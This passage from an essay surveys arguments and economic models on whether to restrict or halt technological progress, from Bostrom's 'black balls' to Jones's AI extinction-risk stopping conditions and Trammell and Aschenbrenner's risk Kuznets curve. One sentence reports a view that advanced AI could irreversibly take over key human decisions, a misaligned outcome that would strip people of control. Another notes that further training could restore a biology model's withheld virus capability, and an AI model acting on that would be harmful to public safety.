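Whether an invention is a black ball also depends on the state of the world when it is invented. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives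 also vary widely. Most people are fairly self-interested, but a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is much less severe than existential catastrophe, so his hypothesis could be true even if no invention will ever cause human extinction.

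### Four kinds of black ball

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, and the explanation would have spread the secret. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 such people, and each could destroy a city.

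The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilisation probably would not last more than a few years.

In "safe first strike", the danger comes from governments. If whichever side attacked first could destroy the other's nuclear weapons and escape retaliation, two frightened but otherwise normal governments might each rush to attack. In "worse global warming", the danger comes from many people each doing a little damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Each person would still have a reason to keep emitting, and he suspects that half the world's population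 might do so to save less than 1 percent of their income.

The remaining kind is an accident that even careful, cooperating people would fail to foresee. His example, "surprising strangelets", is a physics experiment that would convert the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely, but calculations can be wrong. Manhattan Project scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing.

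### Power, morality and relinquishment

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu claim more generally that it is easier to harm than to benefit. A driver on a busy street could kill a dozen people in seconds but will almost never have the chance to save a dozen. If technology multiplies what each person can do while concern for strangers grows slowly or not at all, people eventually have more power than their morality equips them to handle. Persson and Savulescu believe humans already have the means to wipe out life on Earth.

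Harm can be easier to do than good without being more common. Starting a fire takes far less effort than putting one out, yet cities survive. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) notes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. People changed building materials, wrote fire codes and installed alarms rather than trying to invent a match that could not burn a house down. This works because a city can lose a building and its people can learn from the fire. The greater ease of doing harm matters much more when one act could do damage that no later benefit makes up for.

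Even so, Persson and Savulescu do not call for an end to scientific progress. They propose moral bioenhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic or fair-minded. If the trouble is that morality lags behind power, a natural remedy would be to pause progress until morality catches up. A permanent ceiling would follow only if morality could never catch up.

Bostrom doubts that improving people's motives would help much against easy nukes. Nobody knows how many malicious people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future weapon, and the number could be anywhere from one to 10,000. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, halving the number of malicious people prevents disaster in only about 7.5 percent of cases, because the range spans four orders of magnitude and a factor of two is only 0.3 of one. He is more hopeful about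 safe first strike, where changing the motives of a few governments could be enough.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, came closer to asking people to stop. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a cover story for *Wired* in 2000, he warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, partly because their products might copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge (quoted in Nikola Danaylov's *Bill Joy At TED*, 2010). *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks, called the idea unrealistic. But Joy wanted to give up only particular lines of research, so technology could have kept advancing everywhere else.

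### Why Bostrom doubts a general halt

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. People could restrict technological development, or change human motives so that hardly anyone wants to do harm. States could police individuals so closely that nobody could carry out a mass attack, and global governance could become strong enough to control states. He expects only limited help from restricting technology or changing motives. He thinks policing and global governance together could make further research safe against most black balls, but acknowledges that both have serious dangers.

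He calls a general halt "exceedingly unpromising". It would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere in the world, which he thinks is hardly realistic. If it did happen, he thinks permanent stagnation would do so much harm that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

His first objection depends partly on an unusually wide definition of technology, which includes institutional designs, ideologies and scientific ideas. A halt to technology in that sense would forbid new forms of government as well as new machines. An advocate of a ceiling could propose a narrower halt, perhaps only to laboratory science and engineering, but would still need every capable country to take part. The second objection depends on how much good future inventions will do, so it will not persuade someone who expects little from them.

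Bostrom supports selective limits. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because cheaper enrichment would make bombs easier to build and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. He concedes that such choices make no sense if every invention comes as a complete surprise. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, with colour showing how harmful each one is, and suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour.

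Suppose that of the next 100 possible inventions, 10 feel rough and carry a 9 percent risk each, while the other 90 feel smooth and carry a 0.1 percent risk each. Drawing all 100 gives a 36 percent chance of survival, about the same as before. Leaving out the 10 rough ones raises it to 91 percent. A society that drew at random would have to stop after about nine inventions to be as safe. In this example, clues like these let a selective limit allow ten times as many inventions as a general ceiling for the same risk, but a society without them can only impose a general ceiling.

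### Is technology one quantity?

A general ceiling limits the overall level of technology, A, but the danger may depend on which capabilities make up that level. Suppose A is the sum of a society's dangerous capability, D, and its protective capability, P, and the hazard rate is proportional to D/P. A ceiling of A = 3 would permit both a society with D = 2 and P = 1 and one with D = 1 and P = 2, although the first has four times the hazard rate of the second.

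Bostrom notes that before the mid-1960s, American nuclear war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Then both superpowers acquired forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, above all missiles on submarines, and striking first became far less attractive. A ceiling on technology imposed in 1955 would have kept the hydrogen bomb and ruled out the submarines that made war less likely. But a reliable way to track submarines would bring back the old danger.

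Differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, uses this difference by speeding up P and slowing D. It can work even if people eventually invent everything possible, because a vaccine is more useful when it arrives before the engineered disease. Scientists sometimes say that if they don't make a discovery, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that if their work made no difference to the date of the discovery, it would be a waste of time and they should stop anyway.

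Some weapons may never have an adequate defence, and Bostrom accepts that the principle alone does not solve that problem. People also disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, discusses several disputed cases. A missile shield protects the country that owns it, but may also make that country more willing to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who immunises his own side and then releases the disease. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early, arguing that it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. But he gives flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft as clear examples of technology that reduces risk. Protective value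 is hardest to judge for the long-run effects of new inventions, and the principle is meant to guide decisions about those effects.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version that puts more weight on defence. He called it "d/acc", short for defensive accelerationism, though he said the "d" could also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants inventors to concentrate on technologies, such as better air filtering against disease and more secure software, that help people protect themselves without depending on a powerful central authority. Nielsen observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that this position is not solely one of "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

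Buterin's approach needs much less enforcement than Bostrom's policing because nobody has to forbid anything. Its drawback is that it mostly raises protective capability (P) and does little to limit dangerous capability (D). If D doubles, P must also double to keep D/P constant, and building a defence into every home and office usually takes longer than inventing an attack. Where no defence is possible, the only option is to hold back D.

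### Lions and lambs

The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought that separating dangerous technology from the rest of progress would not work for long. *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) argued that industrial societies had so far absorbed the tensions of new technology by expanding over a wider area, but were running out of room on Earth. He thought banning an especially obnoxious technology would not help, because the sciences are too intertwined, and useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs".

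His main evidence was military secrecy. Attempts to keep classified science separate from open science had worked for perhaps five years, and he expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to break down within about ten. His other example was climate control, which he expected within a few decades. He thought the knowledge needed to prevent a hurricane could also be used for climatic warfare.

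If von Neumann was right, selective limits fail, and in the long run only what he called "a total elimination of all technological progress" would work. This is a strong argument for a general ceiling, but he did not want one. A ban would need worldwide enforcement, and he pointed out that an authority capable of this would already have solved the international problems that made the ban necessary. He added that prohibition went against the spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only after the disasters it was supposed to prevent. Rather than a single remedy, he recommended a long series of small, correct decisions.

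Modern biology gives his claim some support. Nielsen's *Which Future?* discusses Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. As a precaution, its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the resulting model is very poor at producing viruses that infect humans. But Nielsen thinks further training could easily restore this ability, and companies have a legitimate reason to do it, because gene therapies use viruses that enter human cells and evade the immune system. He concludes that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world is "intrinsically dual use", meaning it serves both good and bad ends.

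Nuclear weapons are a harder case for von Neumann. The knowledge spread, and by the 1970s at least two people outside government had worked out plausible designs for a homemade bomb. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is believed to have ever had one, because the materials remain scarce and states guard them. This gap between knowing how to build a bomb and having one has lasted about eight times as long as the decade von Neumann allowed. His claim therefore seems to hold better for knowledge than for physical ingredients, but that offers little reassurance about biology. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Matt Clancy, 2024), which weighs the benefits of science against the danger of engineered pandemics, cites research indicating that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been laboratory skill, not access to materials.

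Clancy also argues that even if von Neumann is right that useful and harmful research can be kept apart for only a few years, those years could be valuable if transformative AI is close, since it might bring better defences. In the example of the 100 inventions, suppose people postpone the 10 rough ones but eventually make them all. If nothing else changes, the chance of survival is still 36 percent. If defences built during the delay cut the danger of each rough invention from 9 to 3 percent, the chance of survival rises to 67 percent. The value of a temporary separation therefore depends mostly on what people do with the time.

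Nielsen doubts that all technologies are bound to arrive, because the number of possible inventions grows so fast as knowledge advances that people will never make most of them. In his 2024 notes, he adds that an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a front-door lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. This is a fair reply where delay or reduced use is enough, but not for a weapon that a single person could use to end civilisation, since the ban could not be allowed to fail even once.

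### Seeing the danger in time

Selective limits rely on recognising dangerous inventions. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is hard. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they can see its harm, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

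Von Neumann had similarly written that most first guesses about how a technology will change society turn out to be wrong. Nielsen lists asbestos, leaded petrol, the insecticide DDT and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer as harmful inventions that were meant to be helpful. Such mistakes make selective limits much less effective. If people in the example can identify only five of the 10 rough inventions and go ahead with the other five, their chance of survival falls from 91 percent to 57 percent.

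A general ceiling avoids the dilemma in one respect, because nobody has to know which invention is the dangerous one. But people still have to know when to stop, and they can't work that out from a good record so far. They could stop very early to be safe and give up many harmless inventions, or they could wait for clearer evidence, which might come only from the disaster itself.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly, and keeping alternatives available. This is sensible for power stations and transport systems, which can be built smaller or made easier to replace, but it is harder to apply to published knowledge.

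Bostrom thinks a society could need a defence very soon after noticing a danger, or even before noticing it. He imagines that a leading biology laboratory published a result last week, and that a blogger is now explaining how anybody could use it for mass murder. A society that declared a ceiling the next morning would stop at a level of technology that already included the weapon.

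## Economic models of when to stop and how fast to go

Each draw from Bostrom's urn may bring something useful or something deadly, so a society deciding whether to draw again must weigh the danger against the likely benefit. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled that decision in *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2013), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016. He called his simplest version a "Russian roulette" theory of growth. In each period, one person decides whether to do research. Research will probably raise consumption by a fixed percentage, but it has a small chance of killing the researcher. Without research, consumption stays the same and there is no danger.

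### The stopping condition

The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with the consumption in it. If u(c) is the value of a year at consumption c, and u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption, then a year of life is worth

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

years of consumption. For a small risk, society should continue as long as

g > δ × v(c),

where g is the yearly growth rate and δ is the hazard rate.

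*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) estimates v for the United States. Americans value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. A 1 percent risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, and growth of 10 percent would be worth that risk.

In these models, society eventually stops because v rises as people get richer. Someone who already eats well gains little from a second dinner but a lot from another year of good dinners. If v stayed at 6, the answer would never change. Society stops even though the yearly hazard from new inventions stays the same.

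The evidence on whether v rises is mixed. Jones cites studies that tracked the value of life over time and found it rising about twice as fast as income, but he also cites a comparison across many studies in which it rose more slowly than income. If the second pattern is right, v falls as people get richer, and the model gives them no reason to stop. In a 2010 draft of the paper, Jones found that when the value of consumption falls slowly enough, society does best to keep growing, even though a disaster is then certain to end it eventually.

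### Forty years or four and a half

*The A.I. Dilemma*, published in a journal in 2024, applies the condition to a single technology. In the model, artificial intelligence raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of human extinction. Society chooses how long to use AI. When it stops, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level reached. Jones chose the growth rate to be generous to AI, and he calls his hazard rates "completely made up".

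Since g/δ is 10, society should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let today's consumption be 1. With γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, and

v = 6 + ln c.

This reaches 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold (ln c = 4). At 10 percent annual growth, that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent.

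With γ = 2, each doubling adds only half as much value as the one before, and

v = 7c − 1.

This reaches 10 when c = 11/7, or 1.57 times today's consumption. Consumption grows to that level in about 4.5 years, with a 96 percent chance of survival.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years before stopping | Consumption at the stop (today = 1) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 96% |
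| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 98% |

Population size and the weight given to future years make no difference here, because they multiply the gain and the loss by the same factor.

The evidence on which row is right is mixed. Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, which seems to favour the first. But people's answers on a ten-step satisfaction ladder may be a poor guide to the risks they would accept. In *Life and Growth*, Jones reports that studies of asset prices and labour supply support a γ above 1, often above 1.5. Evidence on how people spread their spending over time is less consistent, and some of it suggests a γ below 1.

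The hazard rate matters just as much. If it is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so society should stop at once whichever row is right. If it is half a percent, society should keep growing for 140 years under log utility, with about a 50 percent chance of survival, and for 11 years under γ = 2. The result that society should stop at once is also sensitive to the estimate of today's v. In a later paper, Jones puts American consumption at $56,000, which lowers today's v to about 4.5. Under log utility, a society facing the 2 percent hazard should then continue for five years.

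The same condition can apply to technology in general. Suppose ordinary growth is 2 percent a year and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the illustrative figure used earlier. Society should then stop when v reaches 20. With γ = 2, that happens after about 55 years, when consumption has tripled. Under log utility it takes 700 years, and society has about a 50 percent chance of surviving that long. These models therefore produce a ceiling, but its timing can differ by centuries between two reasonable assumptions about preferences.

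People at different incomes would also disagree about where to stop, so no single ceiling would suit them all. With γ = 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. If growth is 10 percent, the poorer person should accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year, and the richer one less than 0.8 percent.

### When the technology also saves lives

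Jones's second model in *The A.I. Dilemma* adds longer lives to consumption, the only benefit considered so far. Society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year.

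If AI affects only growth, a society with γ = 2 should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the limit rises to 29 percent. With γ = 3, the limit rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

Most of this increase has nothing to do with wealth. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and a 1 percent death rate brings the total discount rate to 2 percent. A constant benefit of 1 a year is then worth 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. Giving up a sure 50 for a chance of 67 is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing everything is below 25 percent. Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life do not have diminishing returns, and for each person they directly offset the risk of extinction.

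Jones notes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* that he revised this second model in April 2024, so the exact percentages come from the 2023 version. Readers can still check the mechanism by hand. If a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive. A planner who maximizes total well-being would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve that doubling.

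Jones identifies one reason many people will find this hard to accept. His planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each individual faces the same risk. But only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. Someone who thinks the loss of those generations makes extinction much worse should tolerate less risk than Jones's figures allow.

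The model also allows only two choices, to adopt the technology now or never. If society instead waited ten years, an extra 0.5 percent of the population would die each year without the medical benefits, or about 5 percent over the decade. Leaving aside the lost growth, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 5 percentage points. An online post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to Jones's model. After correcting a mistake in the code in August 2025, its author reported that under some assumptions a pause is better than none.

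### Paying for safety, or never building it

A society can also respond to danger by spending money on safety. Jones's fuller model in *Life and Growth* has two kinds of research, one that raises consumption and one that saves lives. If the value of life rises fast enough, scientists should gradually move from the first kind to the second. Consumption then grows more slowly than it could, at 56 percent of the feasible rate on average across the cases he calculated, but it never stops growing. The economy as a whole grows as fast as before because the life-saving sector makes up the difference.

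The two models reach different conclusions about stopping because the death rate depends on different things in each. In the Russian roulette model, it depends on how fast the economy grows, so only zero growth is perfectly safe. The only risk is transition risk, and the model leads to a halt. In the fuller model, the death rate depends on how much life-saving equipment and medicine people have, and more research can provide more of both. This leads to a change in the direction of progress, much like differential technological development.

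Some evidence suggests that research has moved this way. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. Jones admits that this could have other causes, such as health research following the rise in health spending.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. His main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This counts only the benefit to people alive now. When he varied the assumptions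 across 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

Jones's figures support building the technology and paying for safety when the risk is that small, since even the full 1 percent is below the 4.9 percent that a society with γ = 2 should accept. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a more extreme technology, an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They expect that output could then grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year. They ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for that growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk.

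They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. If some of the risk cannot be removed, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all. This result reverses only if utility is unbounded, meaning that enough wealth can make life better without limit.

A bound on the value of a year of life matters so much partly because it limits the extinction risk that any amount of wealth can justify. In Jones's example with γ = 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. That value is 6 today, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. If the alternative is to stay at today's consumption for good, even infinite wealth is worth at most a 14 percent risk of extinction. If the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, the limit falls to 7 percent, because ordinary growth would deliver much of the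 same benefit without that risk. A planner who has already ruled out safer kinds of progress should therefore accept more risk from the dangerous kind.

Growiec and Prettner differ from Jones on whether people can stop using AI once they have started. In Jones's first model, people use AI for 4.5 years and then switch it off. Growiec and Prettner expect that AI would take over the most important decisions, that people could not reverse this, and that extinction might follow much later. If they are right, a limit is useful only if it takes effect before anyone builds such a system.

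### How fast to go while learning

All these calculations assume that the hazard rate is known, but nobody has measured it. Depending on its value, the best time to stop could be immediately or in 140 years, so it makes sense to ask how fast to go while finding out.

In the 2010 draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones already compared the economy to a driver who can go slowly and safely or fast and recklessly. Each generation in the model chooses its own growth rate, and faster growth causes more deaths. When γ is 1 or more, each generation chooses slower growth than the last until growth reaches zero, so the limit on speed gradually becomes a ceiling. But nobody in the model learns anything along the way, so it cannot show the value of caution when the danger is uncertain.

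An invented example shows how waiting can be better than adopting a technology immediately. Suppose a new technology has a 70 percent chance of being safe, in which case adopting it everywhere is worth 100. Otherwise it causes a loss of 150 that nobody can undo. Adopting it now has an expected value of 70 − 45 = 25, so it is better than never adopting it. Now suppose scientists will discover within ten years whether it is safe, and waiting reduces the benefit by a fifth. Waiting and then adopting it only if it is safe is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, more than twice as much as adopting it now.

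This result depends on irreversibility. If the technology proved harmful but people could withdraw it early and lose only 30, adopting it now would be worth 70 − 9 = 61, and waiting would be a mistake.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) developed this argument about transformative technologies such as AI. They concluded that society should adopt them gradually while it learns about the harms. Jones summarises their result as showing that the best policy can involve delay when the harms are irreversible. Adoption would be gradual if some uses are easier to reverse than others. For example, a hospital should use a scheduling program now if it can switch the program off, which resembles the case with a loss of 30, but a power grid operator should wait for better evidence before installing a system that would be very hard to remove.

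The argument assumes that people learn about the technology while they wait. If they can learn only by using it, waiting ten years teaches them nothing, and adopting everywhere at the end is worth only 20, less than the 25 from starting at once. If they instead use the technology at a tenth of full scale for ten years and expand only if it proves safe, the expected value is about 53. Joshua Gans (2025) studied adoption under this kind of learning. Such learning weakens the case for delay, because people can't discover a technology's faults while it is kept off the market.

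### A speed limit that adapts

In practice people learn in both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them. The model has a regulator and a firm, and the firm decides how far to develop or deploy a technology. The technology is either good or bad, but neither the regulator nor the firm knows which. Both learn as the firm expands the technology (learning by doing) and as time passes (learning by waiting). The two kinds of learning can interact, since a side effect may show up only after many people have used a product for many years. The firm can expand the technology or keep it at its current scale, but can never reduce it.

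The firm may know more than the regulator, but it is also more eager to expand. Suppose, in the same example, that the firm receives all of the 100 in benefit but bears only half of the 150 in harm. Society should go ahead if the chance of harm is below 40 percent, while the firm would go ahead at any chance up to 57 percent.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It caps expansion at that level and lets the firm choose freely below it. The cap rises after good news but may stay the same after bad news, which halts expansion beyond that level.

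In their first theorem, the regulator does not know what the firm has learned or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's, and it judges each policy by its worst possible result. The theorem shows that no other policy, including any tax on the technology, has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

Part of the proof is intuitive. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than the path it would choose itself, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that path. The cap guarantees a result at least as good because a firm that stays below it must have a reason, so the regulator benefits from what the firm knows without having to ask. In the example, a firm that holds back for fear of harm must think the chance of harm is above 57 percent, and at that level society would want it to hold back too.

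The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A regulator might announce a heavy future tax but later find that a lighter one would work better. Firms that expect this will not take the announcement seriously. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has the best worst case and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later.

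These results depend on strong assumptions. The regulator has to know how large the benefits and harms would be in each case, observe how far the firm has gone, and be able to impose a penalty that no firm would risk. The results also require a single firm that is never more cautious than society, which excludes a company that holds back for fear of lawsuits. A policy with the best worst-case outcome may also do worse than a well-chosen tax in more likely circumstances.

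A technology may also become safer with time, for example if scientists develop a vaccine. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a bad technology turn into a good one, which is less likely at larger scales. The adaptive limit is still the best policy in their sense, and the regulator has a second reason to go slowly.

### What happens after the stop

A fixed ceiling is the right policy in Jones's stopping models because society knows the growth rate and the hazard from the start and can calculate the final level in advance. In a model with learning, the regulator cannot set that level at the outset and can commit only to a rule for moving the limit as evidence comes in. Premise 2 requires people to recognise the right level in time, which is easier under such a rule because they need to judge only whether the next step is safe enough. But the rule makes premise 3 harder to meet, because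 the regulator has to keep measuring and enforcing for as long as the technology might expand.

Going slowly helps much less against those of Bostrom's black balls that would give no small-scale warning.

The models also differ in what they assume happens after a halt. In the Russian roulette model and the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, stopping removes the danger completely. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a bad technology keeps doing harm every year at whatever scale the firm has reached, and it is harmless only if nobody has started to use it.

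Jones's answer would change considerably if stopping did not remove all the risk. Suppose 0.6 percentage points of the 1 percent yearly hazard come from existing technology and would remain after a halt. Stopping then avoids only 0.4 points, so g/δ becomes 25 instead of 10. With γ = 2, society should continue for 13 years instead of 4.5. This calculation still assumes that further progress cannot reduce the remaining hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute.

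## Whether standing still is safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop Jones's assumption that a society is perfectly safe once it stops advancing its technology. If existing technology could still destroy the society, stopping leaves it exposed to that risk forever.

### Counting danger by level instead of by year

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the technology level, and that technology keeps rising and passes through each level once. The faster it rises, the less time society spends near any one level. So one can add up the cumulative risk, X, over levels instead of years, as the hazard at each level divided by the speed of passing through it:

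X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the number of points that A rises per year.

Suppose the hazard is 0.5 percent a year everywhere between A = 8 and A = 10. A society that raises A by 0.2 a year spends ten years in that range and adds 0.05 to X. At twice the speed, it adds 0.025. A society that stops at A = 9 adds 0.005 every year indefinitely, so its chance of survival falls towards zero.

The danger at higher levels is unknown, but there are only two possibilities. If it eventually falls fast enough, X is finite and moving faster makes X smaller. If it doesn't, X is infinite and a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed. Either way, moving faster does not lower the chance of surviving indefinitely, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. People would see the hazard rate rise sooner and might think the acceleration reckless, but their society would also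 get through the dangerous levels sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and if this happened enough times, a catastrophe would presumably follow. This is a good argument against regressing and then redeveloping, but a weaker one against stopping permanently at the level of 1924, because a society that stayed there would never have built nuclear weapons.

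### When a halt becomes the worse choice

"Sooner or later" can be a very long time. Suppose a society that keeps advancing faces a hazard of 1 percent a year for 50 years and is perfectly safe after that. X is then 0.5, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 61 percent. A society that halts instead is more likely to survive at first, but less likely in the long run. The table shows when its chance of survival drops to 61 percent.

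| Yearly hazard after the halt | Years until survival falls to 61% | Survival over the first century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 50,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 435,000 | 99.99% |

The last row uses an upper bound on natural extinction risk of about one in 8,700 per century, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019). *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay about halting advanced AI, quotes the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the alternative to making such AI go well is to "wait for the asteroid to hit". If asteroids were the only danger, people could wait a very long time at little risk. The case against a halt therefore depends almost entirely on human-made dangers.

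Nobody has measured these hazard rates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's rate at about 0.1 percent a year to match the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. *Extinction risk and longtermism* explains that economists use such figures to discount future benefits, as an allowance for the possibility that nobody will be alive to enjoy them. If the true figure were a hundred times lower, the crossover would move from 500 years to 50,000.

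Whether standing still is safer also depends on how high the risk would peak. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, an online discussion, objected that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the coming peak is very high. If the hazard were 10 percent a year during the 50 dangerous years, the chance of surviving them would be only 0.7 percent. Stagnation at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would offer a better chance of survival for 5,000 years.

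Which society is safer therefore depends on how far ahead one looks. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it is a mistake to focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in a given period. Over the next century, the halted society in the first row has a 90 percent chance of survival and the advancing one has 61 percent, and the next century is the period that people alive today can most easily affect. But someone who wants humanity to last a million years cannot accept a halt that leaves the risk at 0.1 percent a year.

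### Why danger might rise and then fall

So far nothing explains why higher technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that rich societies will pay more for safety. In their model, a society consumes a share x of the most it could, A, and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology adds to danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice reduces it.

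With α = 1 and β = 2, a society that doubles A and consumes everything doubles its hazard. If it instead holds consumption constant and spends the whole gain on safety, the share it consumes, x, falls to a half, and the hazard halves (2 × ¼ = ½). A poor society will prefer to consume more. As it gets richer, the value of life rises, which eventually makes Jones's society stop growing but leads this one to spend on safety and keep growing.

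The hazard rate therefore rises and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curves in which pollution first grows with income and then declines. It would explain why humanity might be in a time of perils, rich enough to build dangerous things but not yet rich enough to give up much for protection. Expected growth also makes people more careful now, because they would lose a better future in a catastrophe.

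Their illustrative simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The hazard peaks around the middle of this century, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, but a permanent halt would lower it far more. The planner spends nothing on safety at today's level of wealth, and a halt would leave it no richer, so the hazard would stay at 0.1 percent a year. The halted society's chance of survival would fall to 65 percent after about 430 years and keep falling after that.

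Slow progress is not enough either. With the simulation's parameters, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to A^(−0.2), so X stays finite only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Under a speed limit of one point a decade, A would rise linearly, the hazard would fall too slowly, and catastrophe would again be certain in the end.

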